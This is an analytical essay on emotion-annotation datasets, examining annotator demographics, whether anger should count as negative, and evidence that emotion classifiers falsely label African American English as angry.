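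De Bruyne recommends that native speakers label texts originally written in their language, and that the emotion labels come from that language too. BRIGHTER follows the first recommendation but not the second, since it uses Ekman's six emotions throughout. During the trial round, the organisers had to explain to Algerian annotators that bitterness or jealousy might count as both anger and sadness. The annotators knew the language well, but they had to fit what they read into Ekman's categories.

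Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*, used BRIGHTER and related data to compare languages. Across all 15, anger and disgust were the pair of emotions that most often occurred in the same text. The share of texts they classed as negative varied widely, with 55.3% in Nigerian Pidgin, 13.4% in Yoruba and 9.1% in isiXhosa. They were puzzled that 66.2% of the isiXhosa texts were positive but only 15.3% of the isiZulu ones, because the two languages are very similar and the texts came from the same source.

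Part of this puzzle comes from how Ahmad and colleagues sorted the emotions. They list joy and surprise as positive, and anger, fear and disgust as negative, but leave out sadness. BRIGHTER's label counts suggest that the percentages omit sadness too, so this may not be just an oversight in the description. For Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the negative share is 20.7% without sadness, close to the published 20.2%, and 34.8% with it.

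In isiXhosa, sadness was the most common label, at 37.7% of texts. Counting it as negative raises the negative share from 9.1% to about 44% in isiXhosa and from 12.5% to about 32% in isiZulu, so isiXhosa no longer looks less negative than isiZulu but more so. Counting surprise as positive is also questionable, since it occurred with sadness 2,380 times and with joy only 1,214 times.

Some of the contrast survives this correction. In BRIGHTER, 54% of the isiZulu texts are neutral, compared with only 13% of the isiXhosa texts. This does not establish that isiZulu speakers are more reserved, because each language had only three annotators. If two of the isiZulu annotators were reluctant to see emotion in a headline, the whole language would look unemotional. Thirteen of the 28 BRIGHTER languages had only three annotators, while English had 122. The sources also vary. All the Yoruba texts are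 news, whereas those in Nigerian Pidgin, Igbo and Hausa include social media posts, which probably explains some of Yoruba's low negativity.

Fluent speakers of one language can also follow different norms. BRIGHTER's Latin American Spanish data consists of comments from Ecuadorian, Colombian and Mexican YouTube channels. De Bruyne cites evidence that emoji use differs between Mexico and Colombia, so a Colombian annotator may misread a Mexican comment despite understanding every word. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that people perceive emotions differently even within a culture, and don't claim that BRIGHTER fully represents any of its languages.

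The Emakhuwa texts are translations from Mozambican Portuguese, and their labels were almost certainly copied from the Portuguese texts, since the label counts in the two datasets differ by at most three texts for any emotion. De Bruyne considers this practice risky because a sentence may not have the same emotional connotation in another language. If the labels were copied, the agreement between the two datasets is not evidence that speakers of the two languages share any norms.

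### Does scoring anger as negative take sides?

Nearly every scheme counts anger as negative. One can argue that this favours one side in a political conflict:

1. Anger can be the right response to a wrong, even if it does no good.
2. The two sides of a conflict often have unequal reason to be angry.
3. A score that counts all anger as negative gives justified and unjustified anger the same mark.
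4. People who use the score hold a negative mark against the speaker.

If all four are true, the side with more reason to be angry comes out worse for it.

The best defence of premise 1 is *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. It begins with a 1965 debate in which the writer James Baldwin argued that America had built its wealth on the unpaid labour of Black people. The conservative William F. Buckley Jr. conceded the injustice but warned that anger about it would only hurt Black Americans. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that such anger makes things worse, but she treats whether it is apt as a separate question. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to be angry because it will only lead to more cheating, the prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't affect whether you have been wronged.

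On this account, anger is apt only if it is proportionate and responds to a real moral violation that the angry person knows about. Apt anger is valuable in much the way that appreciating beauty is. A person who always acted rightly but felt nothing at injustice would be missing something.

Opponents of anger go back to the Stoics, who wanted to eliminate it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that anger involves a wish for the offender to suffer, which would make it wrong in almost every case. Srinivasan replies that someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the hurt without wanting revenge. That seems true of much ordinary anger, and premise 1 requires it to be true of only some.

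Deciding which anger is apt is much harder because, as Bertram (2019) points out in *Haters gonna hate*, such judgements need an independent theory of morality. After the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, a supporter of abortion rights could be angry that women had lost control over their bodies, and an opponent could be angry about decades of what he regards as killing. Each would call the other's anger misplaced. Adding a label for "justified anger" would therefore leave the people who write the annotation instructions with the same political dispute.

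Premise 2 can avoid this problem if it is about circumstances instead of merit. People who have just lost something usually have more occasion for anger than people who are content with the status quo. On abortion, opponents had more occasion for anger while *Roe v. Wade* was in force, and supporters had more after it was overturned. A penalty on anger would then favour whoever is satisfied with the status quo, whether left or right. This is only a tendency, as winners can be furious too. In Srinivasan and Law's interview *The Aptness of Anger* (2026), Srinivasan describes some of Trump voters' anger as inapt and some as a response to real economic insecurity but aimed at the wrong people. Many of those voters would reject both descriptions.

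Premise 3 is true of these datasets. Srinivasan distinguishes anger from disappointment by its moral content: a disappointed person wishes you hadn't done something, while an angry person thinks you shouldn't have. GoEmotions defines anger as strong "displeasure or antagonism", with no mention of wrongdoing. BRIGHTER's guide groups "indignant" and "resentful" with "annoyed", and its example of anger is a complaint about slow internet. The labels therefore record that a writer is angry, but not that the writer is accusing someone of doing wrong.

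One could reply that "negative" describes how an emotion feels and doesn't assign fault. Mohammad describes valence as a dimension running from displeasure to pleasure. Grief is also at the unpleasant end, but people don't usually blame mourners for it. Even Srinivasan, who defends anger, calls it a negative emotion.

The reply refutes the claim that a negative score is biased in itself, as long as the scale measures unpleasantness. Approval and disapproval don't fit that scale well, because a person can enjoy disapproving of something. Anger isn't always unpleasant either. Srinivasan quotes Achilles, who found it sweeter than honey.

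The remaining premise, premise 4, depends on who is using the classifier. Someone who tracks distress after a disaster, or whether patients feel better from month to month, uses valence to measure unpleasantness. So does a researcher who reports that posts became angrier after a ruling and gives the writers' stance and the event they were angry about. In these uses, a high negative score suggests that something is wrong in people's lives, and the natural next step is to find out what the problem is.

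Ahmad and colleagues found many negative texts in most of the Nigerian languages and connected this with research on hateful and toxic content in Nigerian social media. That explanation may be correct, but the emotion labels can't support it because the negative category includes fear. A post by a frightened victim of an attack would count as negative in the same way as a threat from the attacker.

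Platforms could do more harm with the same confusion. If a site uses a classifier to show negative posts to fewer people, a writer with good reason to be angry must either hide the anger or lose readers. Srinivasan uses the term "affective injustice" for being forced to choose between responding aptly to injustice and improving one's situation. Lopez‐Cantero, in *Affective Injustice*, uses it more broadly for unjust interference with people's emotional lives, and includes dismissing the anger of victims of racial or gender injustice. The harm would be greater if the classifier also found anger more readily in some dialects than in others.

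The philosophers Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson, quoted in Stimpunks' *Affective Injustice*, use the term "emotional imperialism" for cases where a powerful group imposes its emotional norms on a weaker one and treats the weaker group's norms as inferior. A valence score alone doesn't do that, but a platform that required people to sound calm to reach an audience might, if it took its standard of calm from one group and mainly penalized another.

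How a site treats grief can show whether it separates an emotion's valence from a judgment of its worth. Anger and grief are both unpleasant, so a site that demotes angry posts but not mourners' posts can't be acting on valence. It has judged that anger is worse, and it should give its users a reason for that judgment, since the valence score can't justify it.

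## How far annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and education change the labels

If students and retirees have different norms for reading emotion, they should label the same texts differently. Researchers have mostly tested for such group differences using traits that are easy to ask about, such as age and gender. Their results look contradictory unless three questions are kept separate: whether the groups differ on average, how much of the disagreement between individual annotators group membership explains, and whether training or testing a model on one group's labels changes the results. Two groups can differ on average even when membership barely helps predict how an individual will label a text, and a model's results may be much the same whichever group supplies the labels.

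### Age and gender in sentiment ratings

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, recruited 1,034 people in the US through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people for short online tasks, and kept the 886 who completed the work properly. They took 500 short clips of people talking to a camera from MOSEI, a standard sentiment dataset, and presented each in four versions: the words alone, the sound alone, the silent picture, and everything together. Each annotator rated 30 of these items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive). The researchers aimed for about 15 ratings per item, and the 886 annotators they kept would supply about 13. They told annotators to rate the speaker's attitude towards the topic, so the labels lie between sentiment and stance.

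Ding and colleagues found that older annotators gave slightly more positive ratings. Each year of age added about 0.0045 points, so a 60-year-old would rate the same clip about 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old, on a scale six points wide. Gender shifted ratings by 0.066 points (standard error 0.032), which is barely statistically significant. Ethnicity had a significant effect only in combination with gender, and the paper gives no figure for education, though its introduction lists both among the traits that matter. The effects didn't depend significantly on whether annotators read the words or watched the whole clip, so they probably apply to text too.

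*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared labels from men and women in four datasets and found almost no differences. Two of the datasets concern feeling. In one, about 1,480 people rated the sentiment of 14,071 texts on a five-point scale. In the other, six people scored 1,000 news headlines for valence and six emotions. The remaining two concern word similarity and what a speaker is committed to believing.

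The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the differences between groups. Suppose men choose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women do. The researchers shuffle the gender labels among the annotators at random and measure the gap between the two new groups, repeating this up to 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger gap than the real one. Each annotator's ratings stay together in the shuffle, so one person who rates everything mildly can't be mistaken for evidence of a gender difference.

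Biester and colleagues found one significant difference between men's and women's labels (p = 0.021). In the sentiment data, men chose the two intermediate ratings more often, while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they decided which ratings to count after a chart had shown them where men and women differed. They found no dataset in which women agreed significantly more with other women than with men, or men significantly more with other men than with women.

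The test for gender differences in emotion labels was almost bound to find nothing significant, because it had only six annotators, three men and three women. Men more often scored an emotion near zero, but six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the split by gender produced the largest gap of the ten, a random split would do so one time in ten. The negative result for anger, fear and the other emotions is therefore uninformative, unlike the one for sentiment.

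None of this conflicts with Smirnov and colleagues' finding about men's posts, because that finding concerned the writer's gender, not the annotator's.

### When 13,000 ratings come from 262 people

Studies of related tasks have reported larger differences. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset produced by 1,484 people, with samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Of these people, 262 rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and 506 rated work emails for politeness, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Both ratings require a judgement of tone, though neither is an emotion label.

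Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, but they also rated the same email about 0.13 points more polite, so they weren't simply harsher judges. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group did. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with a degree rated emails about 0.14 points less polite than people who had finished only high school. Men and women didn't differ significantly on offensiveness and differed by only 0.04 points on politeness.

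The model Pei and Jurgens used to calculate these effects allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but fails to allow for some people being harsher than others. Each person rated about 50 comments. If an age group of 20 people includes three who find everything offensive, the model treats their roughly 150 harsh ratings as independent pieces of evidence about the age group.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Once they gave each annotator a personal baseline, no effect of age, gender, race or education remained on its own. The same was true in a second dataset, of hate speech ratings. Their method deliberately pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the true effects may not be zero. But the result makes POPQUORN poor evidence for a general difference between, say, Black and White annotators. Ding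 and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, so their small age effect doesn't have this weakness.

One interaction between trait and text did survive. The older the annotators were, the more hateful words raised their ratings. Such an interaction can distort comparisons more than a general difference can. If older annotators rated every post 0.2 points angrier, the difference between two political camps' average scores would not change. But if they gave higher anger ratings only to posts with swearing, the camp that swears more would look angrier than it does to younger annotators.

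### Real on average, weak for individuals

A difference between groups can be certain and still predict individuals' ratings poorly. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older annotators rate how angry a tweet is, from 1 to 5. The younger group averages 3.0 and the older group 3.3. Within each group, ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The standard error of the gap is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The gap of 0.3 is nearly seven times as large, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. But each group's average lies only 0.15 from the overall average of 3.15, which gives

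- variance between the groups: 0.15² = 0.0225
- variance within the groups: 1² = 1
- share that age explains: 0.0225 / 1.0225 ≈ 2%

If you picked one older and one younger annotator at random, the older one would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. This is only slightly more than the 50% expected if age were unrelated to ratings.

The choice of pool still matters, because individual differences average out in a large pool and the group difference remains. Suppose the tweet gets the label "angry" if most annotators rate it above 3.15. About 44% of the younger annotators and 56% of the older ones do, so a large younger pool would leave the tweet unlabelled and a large older pool would label it angry. With only three annotators, the chance of an "angry" label is 41% for a younger trio and 59% for an older one. If the cut-off were 2 instead, 84% of the younger group and 90% of the older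 would rate the tweet above it, and nearly any pool would label it angry. A difference of this size changes the labels only of borderline texts.

The shares in real datasets are of the same order. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variance in ratings comes from the annotators' recorded traits and how much from differences between the texts.

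| Task | Annotators' traits | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |

The sentiment row uses the same data as Biester and colleagues, and its traits include some of the annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. For comparison, Hu and Collier explained 72% of the variance in Americans' 2012 presidential votes, though those traits included political attitudes and behaviour. Hu and Collier's calculation adds up the effect of each trait separately, so it would miss a difference that appears only among, for example, older women.

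Even when demographics explain little of the overall variance in labels, they can make a large difference on particular texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels for sexist tweets to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and random error together. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times the odds for a White annotator. If White annotators were evenly divided on a tweet, about 85% of Black annotators would call it sexist. Gender and age made no significant difference.

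### Individual habits and moral values

The last column of Hu and Collier's table could reflect carelessness or consistent personal habits. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) present evidence that some of it is habit. They trained Llama 3, an openly available language model, to predict individual annotators' ratings on five tasks, including sentiment. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions a little, but adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. Once the model had the ID, the traits contributed almost nothing.

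The traits gave almost no help for annotators who weren't in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gains came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which allowed the model to tell them apart from everyone else. The model had learned how those individuals rated, and very little about how groups such as Hispanic women in their forties do.

Some evidence does link labels to annotators' demographic traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that places annotators close together if they label hate speech alike. Annotators with different incomes and levels of education partly separate, but the model calculates their positions from those same traits, so some separation is unsurprising. *P1SCO* (2026), in which annotators could give a social media text several labels for its social dimensions,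 reports that men and women favoured different labels. The differences were significant but modest, and weaker on Instagram than on Reddit or YouTube.

Perhaps demographic traits predict so little because they only roughly indicate what people value. To find out, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) measured values directly in *D3CODE*. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English comments for offensiveness, then answer a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Rating offensiveness is a different task from labelling emotion, since someone can recognise a post as cheerful and still find it offensive. Moral values probably affect judgements of offensiveness more directly than judgements of what a writer feels.

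Davani and colleagues grouped the annotators once by region and once by moral profile, and compared agreement within each group with agreement between the group and everybody else. Six of the eight regions were significantly more cohesive than chance. Only one of the six moral groups clearly was, although it had the highest score of any group, so moral values didn't replace geography as an explanation. Agreement was very low everywhere, partly because the team chose half the comments for being likely to cause disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with outsiders.

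Judgments could still differ considerably between regions. In one comment, the writer asked whether growing American support for abortion, adultery and same-sex marriage changes God's law "an iota". Annotators from North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found it offensive on the whole, while those from Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and Oceania didn't. This grouping would be hard to predict from stereotypes, and it may not be stable. Each comment received about 32 ratings across eight regions, or roughly four per region, and Davani and colleagues present this comment as one of the most divisive.

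Maurer and colleagues used the same data to test which effects would replicate with new annotators. They split the annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. The only annotator trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves was a moral value, how much people care about protecting others from harm. Age, gender and country mattered only in combination with something else. About half of the effects appeared in only one half of the annotators, even though the two halves had almost the same demographics and had rated the same comments.

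### Whether the differences reach a model

Ding and colleagues took three models that other researchers had designed and trained them on MOSEI's original labels. Changing only the test labels produced their most striking result, a difference of 4.9 percentage points in accuracy.

To make new answer keys, they divided their annotators into 16 groups by age and gender and gave each group a weight. They then searched by computer for the weights that brought the labels closest to the original ones and the weights that took them furthest away. The model MulT correctly classified 77.8% of clips as positive or negative with the closest mix and 72.9% with the furthest. The table also shows MulT's accuracy with other answer keys and the accuracy of a newer model, MAG-XLNet.

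| Answer key | MulT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original MOSEI labels | 79.1% | 86.1% |
| New labels, mix closest to the original | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| New labels, US population mix | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| New labels, mix furthest from the original | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Women only | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Everyone except women | 73.2% | 72.6% |
| White annotators only | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Non-White annotators only | 76.2% | 74.8% |
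| Under 30 | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| 30 and over | 77.2% | 75.6% |

The 4.9 points are therefore the widest gap that a deliberate search could find, and real annotator pools may not have either mix. Some of the gap is probably noise. With about 13 ratings per clip and 16 groups, a group's "average" for a clip was often one person's rating, and the search for the worst mix could give such groups a lot of weight.

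Differences between ordinary demographic groups are smaller. The gap between women and everyone else is 3.6 points for MulT and 2.8 for MAG-XLNet, but only 0.4 for the third model. The gap for ethnicity never exceeds 0.4 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that such systems work better for younger, White and female users, but the results for age are mixed. All three models were slightly more accurate against the older annotators' labels, although on finer measures of error they mostly did better against the younger annotators' labels.

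Even the gender gap may partly reflect group size. Women supplied 73% of the ratings, or about ten per clip, against three or four from everyone else, and an average of ten ratings is more reliable than an average of three. Women's averages correlated with the original labels at 0.76 and the others' at 0.60. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, having fewer raters would by itself lower the correlation to about 0.70. The same problem affects Pei and Jurgens's comparison of White and Black annotators. White annotators' averages matched the original scores for their Reddit comments much better than Black annotators' did (0.66 against about 0.4), and Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were mostly White. But their sample mirrors the US population, so only about one of the nine or so ratings per comment comes from a Black annotator, which would itself weaken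 the match.

The top two rows show that changing the annotators and their instructions had a larger effect than any demographic change. MAG-XLNet lost nearly ten points when new people relabelled the clips, even with the demographic mix that suited the original labels best. That is about two and a half times the 3.7 points it lost under the most extreme change in the new pool's demographics. The new annotators worked from written instructions because Ding and colleagues didn't have the original training videos.

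Changing the test labels shows how a model's score depends on annotators, but not whether the model learns their norms in training. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) tested this with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested each kind on new comments with men's or women's ratings. If classifiers learn the norms of a gender, those trained on women's ratings should match women's ratings best. The table shows the share of toxic comments that each kind of classifier found.

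| | Comments men rated toxic | Comments women rated toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on men's ratings | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Classifiers trained on women's ratings | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gender of the annotators who supplied the training labels made a difference of 0.01. Classifiers trained only on men's labels and those trained only on women's both matched men's labels better, probably because women's labels were harder to predict. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, and fewer women had rated each comment. The classifiers missed more toxic comments when tested against women's labels, while the rates for harmless comments were similar. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives, but missed toxic comments are false negatives.

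This is weak evidence that classifiers don't pick up differences between groups of annotators, because women's average ratings were only 0.043 points lower than men's on a five-step scale. The classifiers also only counted words and pairs of words, and a current language model could learn subtler differences. The experiment does show that labels from two different groups can produce nearly the same model. Showing that a classifier has "male" or "young" norms because of its annotators therefore requires comparing it with one trained on another group's labels.

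### What a pool's demographics tell a user

If users know who labelled a dataset, they can tell whose readings are missing from it. If nobody over 40 took part, no voting rule can recover how people over 40 read the texts. Before using the classifier on a debate about pensions, there is good reason to have some people over 40 relabel a sample, especially the borderline texts.

Users can't infer from annotators' demographics which way the labels lean. In POPQUORN, annotators with a degree were stricter about politeness but showed no clear difference on offensiveness, so no single correction works for a pool with too many graduates. The traits that dataset makers record may also not be the relevant ones. For tweets about abortion, an annotator's politics could easily matter more than age.

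Even a balanced pool can be too small to average out differences between individual annotators. If annotators' personal baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average baseline of a three-person pool has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √3, or about 0.29 points, depending on who signs up. That is as large as the gap between younger and older annotators in the example above. For a pool of 82, the size of the GoEmotions team, it falls to about 0.06. In the thirteen BRIGHTER languages with three annotators each, the annotators' personal habits could therefore affect the labels more than their age, gender or education.

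## False anger labels on African American English

Shared dialect may matter more than shared age or gender, because outsiders can misread a dialect's ordinary expressions. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "I be out every Friday", "be" marks a habit. In "she done left already", "done" marks a completed action. "He ain't got no car" uses two negatives for a single negation. Not all Black Americans speak AAVE, and some people who aren't Black use features of it.

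AAVE speakers also have their own norms about tone. "You're a fool" is often friendly banter among African Americans, but White readers may take it as an insult. An annotator who doesn't know this could label a joke between friends as anger, and would probably mislabel similar jokes the same way.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested whether emotion classifiers falsely label African American English as angry. They used 2.7 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014.

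### How the tweets got their reference labels

Dorn and colleagues wrote a program that searched each tweet for features of AAVE, scored each feature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores to get a measure they call dialect density. It was higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (r = 0.68), which suggests that the program does pick up how people there write. But two of the features involve swearing (a reclaimed racial slur and "ass" as used in "I divorced his ass"), so tweets with this kind of swearing count as denser in AAVE.

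They then drew 875 tweets, about half of which had a density of at least 0.07 ("AAVE-dense" tweets). Twelve people labelled them. The in-group was three African Americans fluent in AAVE, and the out-group was nine people who didn't speak it. Annotators rated each of seven emotions as 1 (absent), 2 (slight) or 3 (strong).

Only the in-group annotators set the reference labels for the AAVE-dense tweets, while all twelve annotators contributed to the labels for the other tweets. Dorn and colleagues call these labels "silver" because a few people can't speak for a whole community. Of the AAVE-dense tweets, 76% had labels from two people and 24% from only one. The other tweets averaged 3.4 annotators. When one annotator saw no anger and another saw strong anger, the team recorded slight anger, which counted as anger in the tests.

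### More than twice as many false alarms

Dorn and colleagues looked for models that researchers use and found SpanEmo, which is built on BERT like the original GoEmotions model, in several recent conference papers on emotion. Among tweets with no anger according to the reference labels, SpanEmo labeled 25% of the ordinary tweets and 60% of the AAVE-dense ones as angry.

Both rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. With this low cut-off, SpanEmo found 91% of the angry tweets, but fewer than half of the tweets it labelled angry were correctly labelled. A higher cut-off would lower both rates. The table shows that SpanEmo isn't the only model with a gap between the two rates. RoBERTa-GoEmotions is a classifier trained on the GoEmotions labels. GPT-4o-mini, a small general language model that OpenAI released in 2024, names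 emotions directly, so the cut-off doesn't affect it. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications.

| Model | False positive rate for anger, all tweets | Rate on AAVE-dense tweets divided by rate on others |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |

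GPT-4o-mini has the highest ratio, but its rates work out to only about 7% on ordinary tweets and 21% on AAVE-dense ones. That gap is 14 points, compared with 35 for SpanEmo. Its errors on joy were more lopsided. It missed joy four times as often in AAVE-dense tweets as in ordinary ones, although it missed only about 9% of joyful tweets overall. It also reported joy that wasn't there 1.6 times as often in ordinary tweets. Both differences make AAVE writers look less joyful than other people. Latimer's extra training reduced the ratio for missed joy only slightly, from 4 to 3.5.

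SpanEmo's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its cause is harder to determine. The model's 60% rate comes from roughly 200 AAVE-dense tweets without anger, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way.

### Swearing and neighbourhoods

Dorn and colleagues ran a separate regression for each annotator, model and emotion to see which features of AAVE affected the labels. The slur had an average effect of 0.29 on out-group labels, 0.20 on the models' labels and 0.17 on in-group labels. For "ass", the figures were 0.21, 0.24 and 0.17. The in-group also reacted to swearing, but less strongly than the out-group or the models. These averages include only statistically significant effects, so they are a rough guide to size.

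Swearing also complicates the comparison of error rates. It raises a tweet's density score, so the AAVE-dense half of the sample contains more of it. A classifier that labeled all swearing as anger, in any dialect, would mislabel more tweets as angry in that half even if it handled AAVE grammar perfectly. This error would affect AAVE speakers who swear affectionately, but also anyone else who swears without anger. To separate the effect of swearing from that of dialect, researchers would need to compare AAVE tweets that contain swearing with other tweets that contain just as much.

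Dorn and colleagues also mapped the models' predictions. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents had more predicted anger (r = 0.27) and slightly less predicted joy (r = −0.10). Predicted anger had a stronger, negative correlation with the share of White residents (r = −0.51). A city official looking at such a map would see Black neighbourhoods as angrier.

The correlation alone can't show that this picture is false, because nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets, and residents of some neighbourhoods may really have posted more angry ones. The correlation of 0.27 is also fairly weak, since the share of Black residents would account for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger (0.27²). It is the median over several models, two of which, Llama 3.1 and a small DeepSeek model, barely agreed with human annotators. The error rates are much better evidence of bias than the map.

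### Did annotators teach the models this mistake?

In Dorn and colleagues' labels, in-group annotators marked more of every emotion, including anger, than out-group annotators did, except for disgust in AAVE-dense tweets. Because the out-group did not over-report anger in total, the labels don't fit well with the simple explanation that annotators who don't speak AAVE see too much anger in it and classifiers copy them.

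Out-group annotators could still have labeled tweets as angry that the in-group did not. If the in-group finds anger in 50 tweets and the out-group in 40, but 15 of those 40 are jokes, the out-group reports less anger overall and still has 15 false positives. The slur's stronger effect on out-group labels makes this plausible. Dorn and colleagues scored the models against the in-group labels. Scoring the out-group the same way would show whether this happened, but they report only kappa for the two groups.

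The in-group annotators' higher totals may not come from knowing AAVE either. They also marked more emotion in the ordinary tweets, where knowing the dialect gave them no advantage. The group had only three people, who may just have been more inclined than others to mark emotion.

For joy, anger and disgust, the models' predictions agreed more with the out-group's labels than with the in-group's. None of the models was trained on these annotators' labels, so this agreement is not direct evidence that they learned outsiders' norms. Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021), in *SpanEmo*, trained their model on tweets that Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, had paid 303 crowdworkers to label. About seven people labelled each tweet, and an emotion counted if at least two of them chose it. Mohammad and colleagues had found the tweets by searching for emotional words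 such as "angry", "annoyed" and "fury", and 36.1% of the English tweets ended up with an anger label. A model trained on them will tend to predict anger often, whatever the dialect.

The researchers' norms may have affected who stayed in that pool. Mohammad and colleagues labelled about 5% of the tweets themselves and mixed them in as a test. They discarded all the labels from any crowdworker who got more than 30% of these wrong. The test removes careless workers, but it could also remove someone who knew a dialect better than the researchers did. There is no evidence that this happened.

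RoBERTa-GoEmotions was trained on labels from a very different pool, the 82 Indian annotators of GoEmotions, but its false positive rate for anger also rose by a factor of 2.3. The habits of one pool are therefore unlikely to be the cause. The two pools may both have been unfamiliar with AAVE, and the GoEmotions annotators labeled "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger. But the swearing in the AAVE-dense tweets could also make them harder for any model to classify.

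The reference labels may have contributed too. Dorn and colleagues used only in-group annotators for AAVE-dense tweets and a mostly out-group pool for the others. The models agreed less with the in-group on anger, so they might have scored worse against its labels whatever the dialect. A fairer comparison would use in-group labels for both sets of tweets.

### The same post in two dialects

No later study seems to have repeated this test with a larger in-group, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids some of its problems by comparing two versions of the same post. The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAVE tweets into standard American English and then back into AAVE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results. Six openly available language models then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral.

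The translation itself could change a post's tone. To limit this, the researchers concentrated on posts whose back-translation sounded natural to the native speakers and got the same label as the original. Even among these, the label changed between AAVE and standard English for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. The highest figures come from two models that often gave different labels even to two AAVE versions of the same post. For the other four models, the range was 13% to 21%.

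These figures don't show which dialect looks more negative. A separate check with an older sentiment classifier does give a direction:

| Label | Posts in AAVE | Same posts in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 8,473 | 8,188 |
| Neutral | 5,614 | 4,851 |
| Positive | 3,392 | 4,440 |

Positive labels rose by 31% after translation, while negative labels fell by 3%. This resembles the missed joy in Dorn and colleagues' results more than the false anger. The translation result is weaker evidence than the six-model test because it includes every translated post, and Gemini may have made some of them more cheerful.

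The researchers also tried to reduce the effect of dialect without new labels or training. They calculated how a model's internal activity differs between AAVE and standard English, then added this difference while the model was running. For one model, Phi-4, the share of posts with the same label in both dialects rose from 74% to 86%. Matching labels can still both be wrong, but the increase suggests that part of the problem lies in how models represent AAVE, which they learn mostly from text used in training before any emotion labels are introduced. Replacing the annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

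### Should AAVE speakers set the standard?

AAVE speakers are the right annotators for AAVE tweets if the goal is to label how a tweet would sound to its intended audience. Someone who takes "You're a fool" for an insult has misunderstood the sentence, as a person might misunderstand an unfamiliar idiom. In-group annotators also agreed with each other more about anger than out-group annotators did (kappa of 0.71 versus 0.50).

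Labels can agree without being accurate, however. Sharing the writer's age, gender and race improved accuracy only slightly in Li and colleagues' study. Sharing a dialect may help more, but Dorn and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no labels from the writers. They also didn't know who the writers were, since the density score describes the text. Their in-group therefore shared the dialect of the tweets but may have had nothing else in common with the people who posted them.

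The small size of the in-group is a bigger worry. About a hundred of the AAVE-dense tweets got their reference labels from one person. Four of the twelve annotators were also authors of the paper, and two of its authors describe themselves as speakers of AAVE. Some of the in-group labels may come from people who expected the classifiers to fail, though the annotators were judging tweets, not the models' answers.

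Neither problem obviously explains the result. The in-group found more anger than the out-group, and the rule for combining two labels favoured anger. Both leave fewer AAVE-dense tweets on which a classifier's anger label could count as false. So the in-group labels are a reasonable standard for detecting a large bias, though three people are too few to measure its size precisely.

Asking people what they felt is a better way to check claims about their emotions. *Uncovering Responses* (2025) describes a study of how racial violence affects Black parents in Missouri. The study used both the parents' own reports of their emotions and scores from VADER, a word-based sentiment tool. Researchers can't easily ask the people who wrote old tweets how they felt, but they can ask people in a new survey.

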